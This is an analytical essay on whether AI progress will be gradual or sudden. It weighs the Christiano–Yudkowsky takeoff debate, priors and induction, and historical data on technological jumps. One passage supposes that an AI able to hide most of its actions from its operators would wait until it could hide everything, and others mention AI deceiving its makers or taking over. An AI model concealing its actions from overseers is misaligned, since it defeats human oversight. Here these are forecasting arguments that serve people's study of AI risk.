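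The difference comes from a fact about chemistry: samples of an element generally share their physical properties, though some elements, such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points. Before chemists knew which substances were elements, they could not tell which of these inferences to trust. Norton's slogan is that "all induction is local". A principle broad enough to cover every induction, such as the uniformity of nature, is either too vague to use or false, since the world is uniform only in certain respects.

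On this theory, a list of inventions that improved gradually, however long, supports a prediction about the next one only if some fact explains why they improved gradually and also holds for the new system. Competition between developers might be such a fact, or the need to fix many separate faults one at a time. "Technology" looks more like "wax" than "bismuth", because it covers things as different as windmills, vaccines and encryption. Still, chemists can make good predictions about a particular wax once they know what is in it, and a narrower class of technologies might be uniform in the way that matters for the prediction.

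*The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, argues that the main disputes about induction are over its proper aims and standards, which facts alone do not settle. Two people could agree on all the facts about a new system and still disagree about how readily to go beyond the evidence. This objection limits Norton's theory but does not support the case for continuity, because a cautious standard of inference is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, whether of smooth or abrupt change.

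### Simpler curves

The best argument for smoothness itself appeals to simplicity. A straight trend is a simpler hypothesis than a trend with a break in it, and according to Occam's razor, simpler hypotheses should start with a higher probability. Part of this follows from arithmetic. If a trend can have ten possible slopes, there are ten unbroken lines. A line that changes slope once has ten possible slopes before the break, nine after it and, in this example, 20 possible years for the break, which makes 1,800 combinations. If the unbroken lines and the broken lines each get a total probability of 1/2, each unbroken line gets 1/20 and each broken one gets 1/3,600.

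A prediction of a break in a particular year, to a particular new slope, therefore starts at a 180-fold disadvantage. But the probability of some break is still 1/2. If ten of the 20 years pass without one, half of the broken lines drop out and the probability of a later break falls to 1/3. The same arithmetic applies to jumps. Counting combinations gives good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the date and size of a jump, but no reason to think that a jump won't happen. To conclude that, a forecaster must also assume that the unbroken lines have more than half of the probability to begin with.

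Statisticians build such an assumption into priors over functions, which assign probabilities to whole curves. A common type, the Gaussian process, includes a formula for how closely the values at two different times should agree. One popular formula sets their correlation at

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the number of years between them and ℓ is a number that the statistician chooses. For values five years apart, the correlation is 0.88 if ℓ is ten years and 0.04 if ℓ is two. Other formulas allow kinks or sudden steps. Smoothness is a setting, in other words, and the mathematics works equally well with any value of it. A statistician can also estimate ℓ from earlier data, but then the smoothness comes from experience.

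Simplicity also depends on what the forecaster plots. Norton notes that any curve becomes a straight line if one of the axes is suitably rescaled. Scientists who study growth try exponential curves first, and those who study cycles try sine waves, although both need infinitely many terms when written as polynomials. They choose these curves because of what they believe about the process. In the chain-reaction example, a straight line fitted to the multiplication factor k gives a very different forecast from a simple curve fitted to the neutron totals.

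### Priors that present data cannot correct

Choosing the wrong prior would matter little if evidence soon corrected it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that evidence will not soon correct the prior for some events. It calls a probability canonical if the evidence brings all reasonable scientific frameworks to roughly the same figure, and argues that the chance of AI destroying humanity is not canonical. By contrast, the chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even for people who have never seen one hit, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it.

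The argument treats each framework as a programming language, in which a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to express it. A language with built-in terms for AI systems that deceive their makers can describe a catastrophe briefly, while one with built-in terms for stable institutions can describe a safe outcome briefly. A program of fixed length can translate between the two languages, which limits how far their probabilities can differ. But even if the translations in both directions took only 10 bits in total, the odds could differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough for a catastrophe to have a probability of 97% under one framework and 3% under the other.

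If both frameworks fit everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so both sides keep the odds they started with, and more data of the same kind won't change them. Some news may even widen their disagreement, because the two sides interpret it differently. The post's example is a new AI model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws.

A commenter replied with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever struck, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading for them. They can work out what will happen from physics and geology. He argued that people who disagree about AI likewise rely on models of algorithms and economics that everyday evidence can test, and that strong evidence is common. The author answered that the inhabitants all accept the same mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI.

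The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to more than catastrophes. "Gravity works until next Tuesday" fits every past observation as well as "gravity works" does, so the likelihood ratio between them is also 1. No present data can refute it, just as none can refute the hypothesis that emeralds are grue. Asteroid forecasts are canonical only because a well-tested theory leads everyone to give such hypotheses a tiny prior. Whether AI forecasts are in the same position depends on whether the rival models predict the same things up to the catastrophe, and the post gives no evidence that they do. Its remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on some earlier event and what it would show, which would work only if their models differ about something observable.

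"Smooth progress throughout" and "smooth progress until 2035, then a jump" predict the same record up to 2035. Smooth years are evidence against a jump that could come at any time, as in the example with 20 possible dates, but not against a jump that needs a threshold nobody has reached yet. A forecaster who dismisses that second kind of jump is relying on her prior. She may think the unbroken curve is simpler, but then she needs to explain why simplicity on that measure is a guide to the world. Or she may have seen many such curves continue, in which case her prior is based on cases that other people can check, not on ignorance.

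## Arguments from experience and competition for expecting smooth change

Ignorance gives no reason to expect smooth change rather than jumps, so defenders of continuity have to argue from something they know. Rohin Shah draws on experience in other fields, where new discoveries have rarely had a large effect immediately, and he expects the same of the next field. Paul Christiano argues from competition that when many people want something valuable, someone will build a weaker version before anyone builds the full one.

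According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano's 2018 essay on gradual change revisited some of the arguments Hanson had used ten years earlier and added new ones. Hanson thought AI would begin with computer copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely, but the case for gradual change doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Shah's unknown common reason

Shah gave his argument in the 2021 exchanges, in answer to Rob Bensinger:

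1. In a great many fields, people have very rarely discovered something that had a large effect at once.
2. Some common reason probably explains this, even if nobody knows what it is.
3. Without further information, one should expect that reason to hold in the next field too.
4. So a new discovery in that field will probably not have a large effect at once.

Shah assumed the first premise for the sake of argument. If the second is false, fields have nothing in common that determines how hard their discoveries are to find or how large an effect those discoveries have, and the history of shipbuilding has no bearing on AI.

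A long record of smooth change favours a common reason for it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each field has a 10% chance of a jump if there is a common reason. If there is none, a forecaster doesn't know what to expect of any field and gives each a 50% chance. Ten fields then develop without a jump. The probability of this record is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, with a common reason and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, without one, a likelihood ratio of 357. If the forecaster initially gave a common reason a 1% chance, she should now give it 78%. Her probability of a jump in the eleventh field falls from about 50% to 19%.

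She can do all this without knowing the reason. Doctors likewise began relying on aspirin in 1899, though they didn't know how it relieved pain until John Vane worked it out in 1971.

The third premise is harder to defend. A reason that holds in those ten fields but not in the eleventh fits the record as well as one that holds in all eleven, so the record is not evidence against the narrower reason. How far the pattern extends depends on what produces it, as with Norton's samples of wax.

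Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely sided with Christiano, offered the law of large numbers as a possible reason to expect smooth progress. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent contributions, each with a standard deviation as large as its average. The total then typically varies by 1/√n of its own size, which is 10% for a hundred contributions and 1% for ten thousand. This averaging fails if one discovery can outweigh all the others combined, however many people contribute. Shulman thought the record, including that of computer science, showed that ideas are not lumpy enough for it to fail.

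Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that innovation is competitive in most fields. He also thought the record might reflect a bias among forecasters, who usually overestimate how much a new technology differs from old ones.

### Bensinger's objection from physics

Bensinger accepted the form of Shah's argument but doubted that it could justify much confidence. He said that an invention's effect on the world is not a simple physical property and that "physics doesn't know what 'impact' is". He could not think of a physical mechanism that would make the first aircraft, the first atomic bomb and the first AGI all have small effects, since how much each can do depends on how it works.

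He asked his opponents to imagine two universes. One has an algorithm, different from current methods, that can reason about science as well as a person can and doesn't need enormous computing power. The other has no such algorithm. He saw no reason for ships to be larger or bridges longer in the first universe. If they are the same in both, the record of ships and bridges is equally probable in each, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

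Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI progress for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied that bridges and AI are comparable because people try hard to improve both, and that they need not be physically alike. On her reading, AI Impacts was asking how often someone in such a field finds an idea that does much better than everyone else's steady effort. Her reply gives Bensinger a mechanism, though it is social rather than physical.

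A social mechanism doesn't fully support Shah's conclusion. Ngo pointed out that if great leaps of insight are rare, people are more likely to reach AGI by a route that doesn't require one. Bensinger answered that we can't infer from this what the resulting system can do. A bomb's explosive power, for example, depends on its physics, not on how hard it was to invent.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, saw a practical problem with Bensinger's argument. Many start-ups say they are about to transform an industry, and whether they succeed depends, as with AI, on physical facts that an outsider doesn't know. If not knowing such facts were enough to give a jump in AI more than a 5% chance, Karnofsky didn't see how to avoid giving all of those companies more than 5% too. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who has made a great deal of money but has also backed many companies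 with grand plans for physical products. Karnofsky thought none of them had come close to carrying out those plans.

Bensinger therefore needs a reason to treat intelligence differently from other products. He had already argued that general intelligence once allowed humans to take over the world, while no drink has led to anything similar. A person who knows only this should find the idea of an AI taking over less absurd than the idea of a coffee company doing so.

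### Christiano's slightly worse version

The argument of Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, can be set out without any list of past inventions:

1. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful system than to build the system itself.
2. The slightly worse version would have nearly as large an effect and be nearly as valuable.
3. Many people will try to build anything that valuable.
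4. So someone will build the slightly worse version first, and the world will feel most of the effect before the full system exists.

By the same reasoning, the slightly worse version should have had a slightly worse predecessor. If each version has 90% of the effect of the next, the version ten steps back has 35% of the final effect, and the one twenty steps back has 12%.

Christiano also used the profit motive to argue for smooth change. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and make enormous profits for six months.

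Yudkowsky agrees that precursors nearly always exist, but he rejects the second premise. A precursor with 19 of the 20 critical ideas does not necessarily have 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the effect. How much it achieves depends on how the ideas combine. Nineteen ideas would give 95% of the result if each of the twenty added an equal amount, but nothing if the result required all twenty.

He asked where the earlier cryptocurrency was with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions, and where the company was with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered Flyer of 1903, but none of these was a powered aeroplane that flew 80% slower.

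Bitcoin and the Wright Flyer are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because an ability can appear suddenly and still take effect slowly. Both appeared without a close rival, but they had little effect at first. Bitcoin was worth almost nothing in its first year, and Christiano thinks people had to make the Flyer much better before it was important. Cotra explained that Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are working to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. By contrast, hardly anyone was trying to make flying machines go higher.

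Amazon is a better example for Yudkowsky's view. Shulman noted that in winner-take-all markets, a slightly better company can end up with most of the business. A small difference in quality can therefore have a very large effect.

A slightly worse version of a technology is sometimes useless because of the conditions it operates in. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators would expect to be caught, so it has an incentive to wait until it can hide everything. Yudkowsky's commercial example is e-gold, an earlier digital currency. He said that improving it by 10% would have been pointless because it would still have been illegal. Someone had to invent a currency that regulators could not easily stop.

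The premises also don't specify how long the precursor arrives before the full system. Yudkowsky complained that readers hear "before" and think of five years, when it could be five days. Christiano's answer is that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, so it overtakes the old one while both are improving at an ordinary rate. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when its usefulness was doubling about once a year, since an AI improving that fast would overtake them long before any AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

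Suppose a new method does a tenth as much as the old one and doubles every year. It takes about 3.3 years to catch up, and anyone who plots both curves can see this coming. But people may invest little in the new method while it is worse, then move their money over all at once when they see it overtaking the old one. Its progress would then speed up sharply just as it became important. Christiano thinks that in large fields investors notice well before the new method catches up, and he gives solar power and digital computers as examples.

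### Thiel's secrets

The third premise, that many people will try to build anything so valuable, assumes that they know what to build. Yudkowsky objected to it using Thiel's idea of a "secret", which is something important and discoverable that few people, if any, know yet, and that gives an advantage to whoever knows it. Thiel believes that people in developed countries have largely stopped looking for secrets, and that this is partly why innovation in physical products has slowed.

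According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's argument requires a field with no secrets left, where everybody knows which approaches will pay and is free to invest in them immediately. In such a field, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to AGI before someone else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought the Covid pandemic showed that the world is far from this. Anyone could have worked out that fast vaccines would be worth a great deal in a pandemic, but nobody had factories waiting to make them.

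Yudkowsky thinks the Wright brothers knew a secret. Christiano accepts that they knew a few things others didn't, but thinks they had so little competition because the first aeroplane was worth so little. Bensinger summarized Christiano's view as everyone knowing where the treasure is and also knowing that it won't make them rich.

Christiano's view rests on two generalisations, that valuable inventions usually take a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more people. The more people have already searched an area, the less likely it is that they have all missed a small idea with a huge payoff. Yudkowsky agreed that such inventions take a lot of work, but said that 20 or 200 people may be enough to do it, and that teams of core researchers often gain little from growing beyond about 50. To reach Christiano's conclusion, one must also assume that several companies will each invest billions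 first, and that those first billions will already buy a large part of the benefit.

One critic suggested that Christiano has cause and effect backwards. Many people will work in a field that offers many small, worthwhile improvements, but most will stay away from one that offers only a few very large discoveries, because they would find nothing. A crowded field would then be good evidence that progress is gradual at present, but poor evidence that no large discovery remains.

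The same critic asked where one field ends and another begins. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flying machines, but many more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any jump, a defender of Christiano's premise can define the field narrowly and say that it was uncrowded. Christiano avoids some of this problem by starting from the task people care about, which can be as broad as making money, and predicting that an obscure technology will rarely overtake the best existing one at that task.

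### Who has the burden of proof

Yudkowsky's broadest objection was that Christiano's essay never argued that a slow takeoff was more likely to begin with. The essay considers the arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time, gives a reason why each might fail, and concludes that a slow takeoff is still more likely, which follows only if it was more likely at the start. Yudkowsky said readers were left to think of some technologies that had developed smoothly and treat them as the default.

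To test this, he imagined an essay from a mirror universe, whose author assumes that takeoff will be fast and painstakingly shows that each argument for a slow one might be wrong. The mirror essay has the same form as Christiano's but reaches the opposite conclusion, so the form alone can't support either conclusion. Showing that the evidence on one side is weak doesn't change the prior, so a reader who started at 10% or 90% for a fast takeoff stays there.

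He also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. If a past case of sudden change happened in different circumstances, it may be weak evidence about AI, but the difference in circumstances is not evidence that AI will develop smoothly.

Yudkowsky also suspected that people apply gradualism only where they already know it works. He had heard second-hand that Steve Jobs looked for a successor 90% as good as himself to run Apple and could not find one. He thought a gradualist should have expected plenty of candidates among billions of people with nearly the same design. Shulman replied that ordinary statistics predict such gaps when a job requires several rare traits at once. If three independent traits each occur in one person in a thousand, only about eight people in a world of eight billion have all three. Christiano said he had never meant his claim to cover differences between people.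 He expected future technology to resemble past technology, and future elections to resemble past elections.

Christiano's best reply to the mirror essay is that ordinary technologies such as batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve without drama in most years. A mirror essay about batteries would therefore be wrong nearly every year. Yudkowsky is not astonished each time, so Christiano argues that he must be starting from something like "this year is probably going to be boring".

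The mirror test therefore works against an essay that merely assumes its default, but not against one that bases its default on a record. Yudkowsky can still deny that the record of batteries applies to AGI. He thinks AGI belongs in a group with natural selection and humans, although he admits that this group is too small and too varied to support a proper outside view. Christiano asked why chimpanzees and present-day AI are not in the group too.

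### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains but are built on much the same plan. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" and less than 10% of their effect on the environment, which directly contradicts Christiano's second premise. He added that nothing in human evolution rewarded nuclear engineering, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be capable of it.

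Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. Evolution cannot look ahead to what will benefit a creature's distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the group. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but a species' other traits can change fast. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve gradually.

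Christiano added that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much the human case can reveal about intelligence. Suppose intelligence is an ordinary technology that improves smoothly when someone tries to improve it. Let p be the probability that evolution would have produced a sudden rise anyway, because it was selecting for other things. If intelligence is instead inherently prone to jumps, the probability of a sudden rise is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most

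1 / p

If p is 1/2, the human case can raise a 10% belief in inherent jumpiness to at most 18%. If p is 1/10, the same case can raise that belief to at most 53%. Yudkowsky in effect argues that p is small, because theories designed to explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior.

Yudkowsky also argued that the human case is informative whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution works by adding genes, and not very many separate humans from chimpanzees, yet humans became able to do many new things at once. So somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, one can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". AI developers might come across such a place too. He conceded that they might take a different path, because gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, learns differently from evolution. The existence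 of such a design also doesn't show that developers will reach it before building and selling many weaker systems.

Ngo asked why other animals have so little culture, and gave rough probabilities for which explanation matters most. He gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution does not select directly for cultural skills. He gave 40% to cultural skills being of little use to animals without better general and social abilities, and 15% to the skills being too complex for those animals to acquire. The last two explanations suggest that an ability can appear or become valuable abruptly once others are in place, even if someone has been trying to improve it all along.

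Research on how skills spread supports the idea that culture suddenly becomes more useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of transmission lasts about ten steps on average. At 95% it lasts twenty, and at 99% a hundred. As copying steadily improves, the time that knowledge survives rises faster and faster. A commenter on the essay objected that the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually, because some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house.

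In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Shah defended Christiano with an example from his own education. Suppose he studies physics for years and then, needing some abstract algebra, learns it very quickly. His ability in algebra jumps but his ability in physics does not, because he had been trying to learn physics. His point was that "evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". Shah and Ngo also considered breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected this progress to be much smoother than human evolution was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt.

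Developers could also neglect simple but powerful improvements to AI, as evolution did. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all of them. He recalled that the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text, which is easy to measure, and hoped that other skills would follow. If developers build AGI this way, they will select for one skill and get others as a by-product, as happened in evolution.

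Christiano's side can also reply that, if culture made the difference for humans, it did so through a feedback loop. Early humans had little accumulated knowledge to learn from. As they got better at learning from one another, they accumulated more, which made learning even more valuable. Language models have had a vast stock of human writing to learn from since the beginning, so this feedback cannot start suddenly for them.

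The human case shows that a close precursor does not always have a comparable effect. It provides much less evidence about how often a precursor lacks one when people are paying for the effect itself, because nobody was paying for it during human evolution.

### What a field has to be like

Christiano's argument is much stronger for some fields than for others. It needs three conditions, and each was missing in a case the participants discussed.

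| Condition | Why the argument needs it | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy investment | A small group cannot easily outdo everything the field has already tried | The Wright brothers, in a field with little money |
| Many competitors | If one group overlooks a weaker version, another will build it | The first atomic bomb, built by a single secret programme |
| Saleable intermediate versions | Someone has a reason to build and use each step | A reactor just short of a self-sustaining reaction, which gave little useful power |

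The semiconductor industry comes closest to meeting all three. Yudkowsky accepted that AGI could emerge from an industry like that, through many small improvements that each pay for themselves, but objected to treating this as the default. He noted that even in chip-making, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC led its competitors in 2021, as Intel had before it.

Unlike many industries, AI also depends on a key resource, computing power, that has been getting rapidly cheaper. Ngo asked whether computing power and new ideas are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power fills the gaps between ideas and makes progress smoother. If they are complements, more computing power makes each idea more valuable, so an idea that people overlook for ten years may cause a much larger jump when they find it. Ngo was very uncertain, but suspected that in AI the two had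 shifted from being substitutes towards being complements.

Shah's argument instead requires that jumps have in fact been rare and that whatever made them rare also applies to the new field. If competition made them rare, his argument fails wherever Christiano's does, and the two together are hardly stronger than one. If they were rare because every complicated machine has many faults to fix, his argument could hold even for a single secret project.

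Christiano also appeals to the historical record. When a critic asked where one field ends and another begins, he replied that the same doubts apply to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If small groups with an obscure idea often leapt ahead of a crowded field, jumps should be common in those industries.

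## How often technologies have jumped

Shah and Christiano both argue from the rarity of large jumps in the past. Two investigations have tried to count the jumps, one from long numerical records and the other from quick judgments about a broader range of technologies. They found a big jump in 32% and 24% of their cases, far above the 5% forecast for AI that came up repeatedly in the 2021 exchanges. Much of the gap arises because the counts cover whole histories, while the forecasts concern one moment.

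### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts began its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) by collecting about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress. The researchers asked people on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each suggestion they investigated, they looked for a measure that the invention should have affected and for historical data on that measure. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, the measure was the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They set many suggestions aside because they found no usable data.

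The study's final set had 38 trends in about 21 areas. In 20 of these trends, at least one new record was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them larger than a hundred years. Many came from sparse or noisy records, and only 14 were both large and robust, meaning clearly outside an established trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

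| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
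| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

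On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or one in a thousand years. These jumps were about 1.4% of new records, but they were so big that they made up 14% of the total progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. At first, many suggested examples had failed, which she took as a sign that few jumps existed, but the group later came across several without looking for them.

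She also warned that the group had picked its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps. The 32% is therefore at best an upper limit on the chance that an arbitrary trend contains one. AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, not how often they occur in a well-defined class of measures. One bias works in the opposite direction, since the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

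An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin did not cause a jump in any measure of syphilis that the group examined. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and it seems to have been hardly more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the present boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

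### Fifty technologies from a list

In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid this selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. They ranged from ceramics and candles to rockets and the transistor. For most of them, he read the Wikipedia article and used his own judgment. He concluded that 19 had plausibly jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not.

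He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, leaving four, or 8%. He considered that test too strict because it excludes real jumps that are poorly documented. The gap between 8% and 24% comes from his guess and does not measure the uncertainty from sampling only 50 technologies. He also suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

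AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies, which allowed a small check of Sempere's guess. He had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and an AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had confirmed three of them, all large and robust. That is slightly more than the third he had assumed. At that rate, about five of his 12 would be confirmed, or 10% of the whole list. Seven cases are too few to show more than that his guess was reasonable.

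The researcher also objected that some entries are much broader than others. "Robotics", for example, covers many more inventions that could have jumped than "condoms" does. Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each group, although medium-sized jumps were more common among the broad ones.

Several entries are open to dispute. Sempere listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical. Shah replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced, and that their advantages took decades of further work to appear. Another commenter looked at how many computations a dollar could buy. According to data the economist William Nordhaus published in 2007, this number grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention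 in 1959.

The dispute over printing was about the cause. Sempere had suggested that Gutenberg's press succeeded suddenly because it applied a Chinese method to a much simpler alphabet. A commenter replied that European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and that Gutenberg's way of casting type had no Chinese precedent. Shah was willing to count printing as a jump, but thought it happened partly because few people had been trying to improve book copying. AI Impacts had not found a robust jump. Book prices fell sharply after the press, but they had apparently fallen about as much shortly before, when paper replaced parchment.

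Of the other ten big jumps, Shah accepted nuclear weapons and spaceflight, and thought rockets and aluminium probably belonged on the list too. He considered the aeroplane irrelevant to the argument because it had little effect at first, and he thought radar showed only that more effort brings more progress. With printing and the two probable cases included, his total is five out of 50, or 10%. The list may also have missed some big jumps. Sempere rated cryptography as a medium jump because of the one-time pad, but a reader thought the real break was a method published in 1976 that lets two strangers agree on a secret key while others listen in.

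### From a whole history to one decade

Despite these quibbles, Shah called 24% a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. He and Yudkowsky were discussing a jump around the time AI reaches roughly human-level intelligence. Shah put the chance of that jump well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that his whole view was mistaken. His estimate was lower because a field is much less likely to jump at a particular point than at some point in its history.

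The arithmetic is simple if the chance of a jump is the same every year. With a yearly chance r, the chance of at least one jump in n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

At AI Impacts' average rate of 0.001 per year, the chance of a large jump in a trend is 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century and 32% over about 385 years. A third of trends had a large jump, but using that fraction as the chance of one in the next ten years would give an estimate about thirty times too high.

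Sempere assumed that some technologies never have a big jump. For those that do, he found an average wait of 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and he converted this to a chance of roughly 1% a year. At that rate, a technology known to be of this kind has a 9.6% chance of a big jump in a given decade. If only 24% of technologies are of this kind, the chance for an arbitrary one is 0.24 × 9.6%, or 2.3%. If the share is 8%, his stricter figure, the chance is 0.8%.

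A long period without a big jump should lower the estimate further. Suppose a technology has gone 60 years without one. A technology of the kind that jumps would have a 55% chance of going that long without a big jump, compared with 100% for any other technology. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one is the kind that jumps falls from 24% to 15%, and the chance of a jump in the next decade falls to 1.4%.

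For AI, Sempere raised his figures to a 30% chance that a large robust jump ever happens and, if it does, a 2% chance of it happening each year. He said he had not done this in a principled way and might well change his mind. Together, these figures give about a 5.5% chance of a jump within a decade, close to the 5% he had found surprisingly low.

A milestone is a level of performance, not a date, so the chance of reaching it in a jump has to be calculated differently. Suppose a measure rises slowly from 0 to 50, jumps to 64, and then rises slowly to 100. The jump takes up a tiny part of the history and may be only one record among a hundred, but a level chosen at random beforehand would have had a 14% chance of being passed during the jump. This is what AI Impacts' finding that 14% of progress came from large robust jumps means.

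| Question about an average trend | AI Impacts' figure |
|---|---|
| Did it have a large robust jump anywhere in the period studied? | 32% |
| Will it have one in a given decade? | About 1% |
| Will the next record be one? | 1.4% |
| Will it pass a given level during one? | 14% |

A jump is thus less than half as likely at a milestone as over a whole history, but much more likely than in a decade. Shah's point still holds, but less strongly than it would seem from dates alone. All four figures are probably too high for an arbitrary trend because of how the group chose its cases, and none is adjusted for any reason to expect a jump at that particular level.

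Shah had other reasons for going below 5%. People had worked hard on AI for 60 years, so he expected them to have found most of the easy improvements already. He could not point to anything that should cause a jump in AI, whereas he thought people could have foreseen nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. Finally, the jump under discussion was enormous. In their analogy, the first bomb able to destroy a city would also have to destroy the Earth. He gave a higher probability to smaller breaks, such as world output doubling in one year before it had doubled in four.

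### Which years to count

The yearly rate of big jumps depends heavily on how much early history is counted. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1% a year. Aluminium, printing and flight all have histories that include many centuries in which little happened. Leaving out printing and starting no earlier than 1750 raised the rate roughly tenfold. The AI Impacts estimate is also sensitive to long records. Its yearly rate of 0.001 is an average over trends, so a record of a few decades counts as much as one of millennia. Pooling the years of every measure lowers the rate to about 0.0002.

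Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found happened after 1800, which is a reason to use the higher, modern rates. Better records may explain part of this. Grace saw no obvious upward trend since 1800, and seven of the nine events that caused robust jumps after 1900 had happened by 1960.

There might be few later jumps because their size is measured in years of progress. One reader objected that a hundred-year jump becomes much harder as ordinary progress speeds up. The Royal Navy's warships had been growing at a rate that made them about one and a half times as large after a hundred years. For a technology that doubles every two years, a hundred years of progress would be an improvement by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.

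In the discussion of Sempere's count, a participant imagined a secret American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, spending about a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about a hundred million. Computing power for the largest AI systems had been growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap would have put the programme less than four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts' method would not have recorded even a moderate jump.

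Years of progress are still a sensible unit for estimating how much sooner than expected a capability will arrive, but a poor one for estimating how large a surprise one new system could be. A low count of hundred-year jumps in fast-moving fields is therefore weak evidence about the size of such surprises.

### Thresholds

Four of the ten events on AI Impacts' list concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. All four involved a technology that was useless for the crossing until it could go the whole way. Such a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose ships cross at 30 knots and gain 1 knot a year, while a new flying machine starts at 10 knots and gains 10 a year. If the machine has enough range in its third year, it crosses at 40 knots, about 7 years ahead of the ships' trend. If it needs twelve years to get the range, it crosses at 130 knots and is 88 years ahead. Its speed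 improves at the same rate in both cases, and the second jump is larger only because the machine improved for longer before it could make the crossing.

The non-stop flight of 1919 followed this pattern. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in about 16 hours at an average of 106 knots, in a modified bomber, after the *Daily Mail* offered a large prize. The jump came from outside the shipping industry, and a lack of interest in speed doesn't explain it, since shipping lines had been competing for about eighty years to run the fastest liner. Christiano could answer that a bomber with a crew of two was no substitute for a liner, and that passengers gained nothing from the flight itself.

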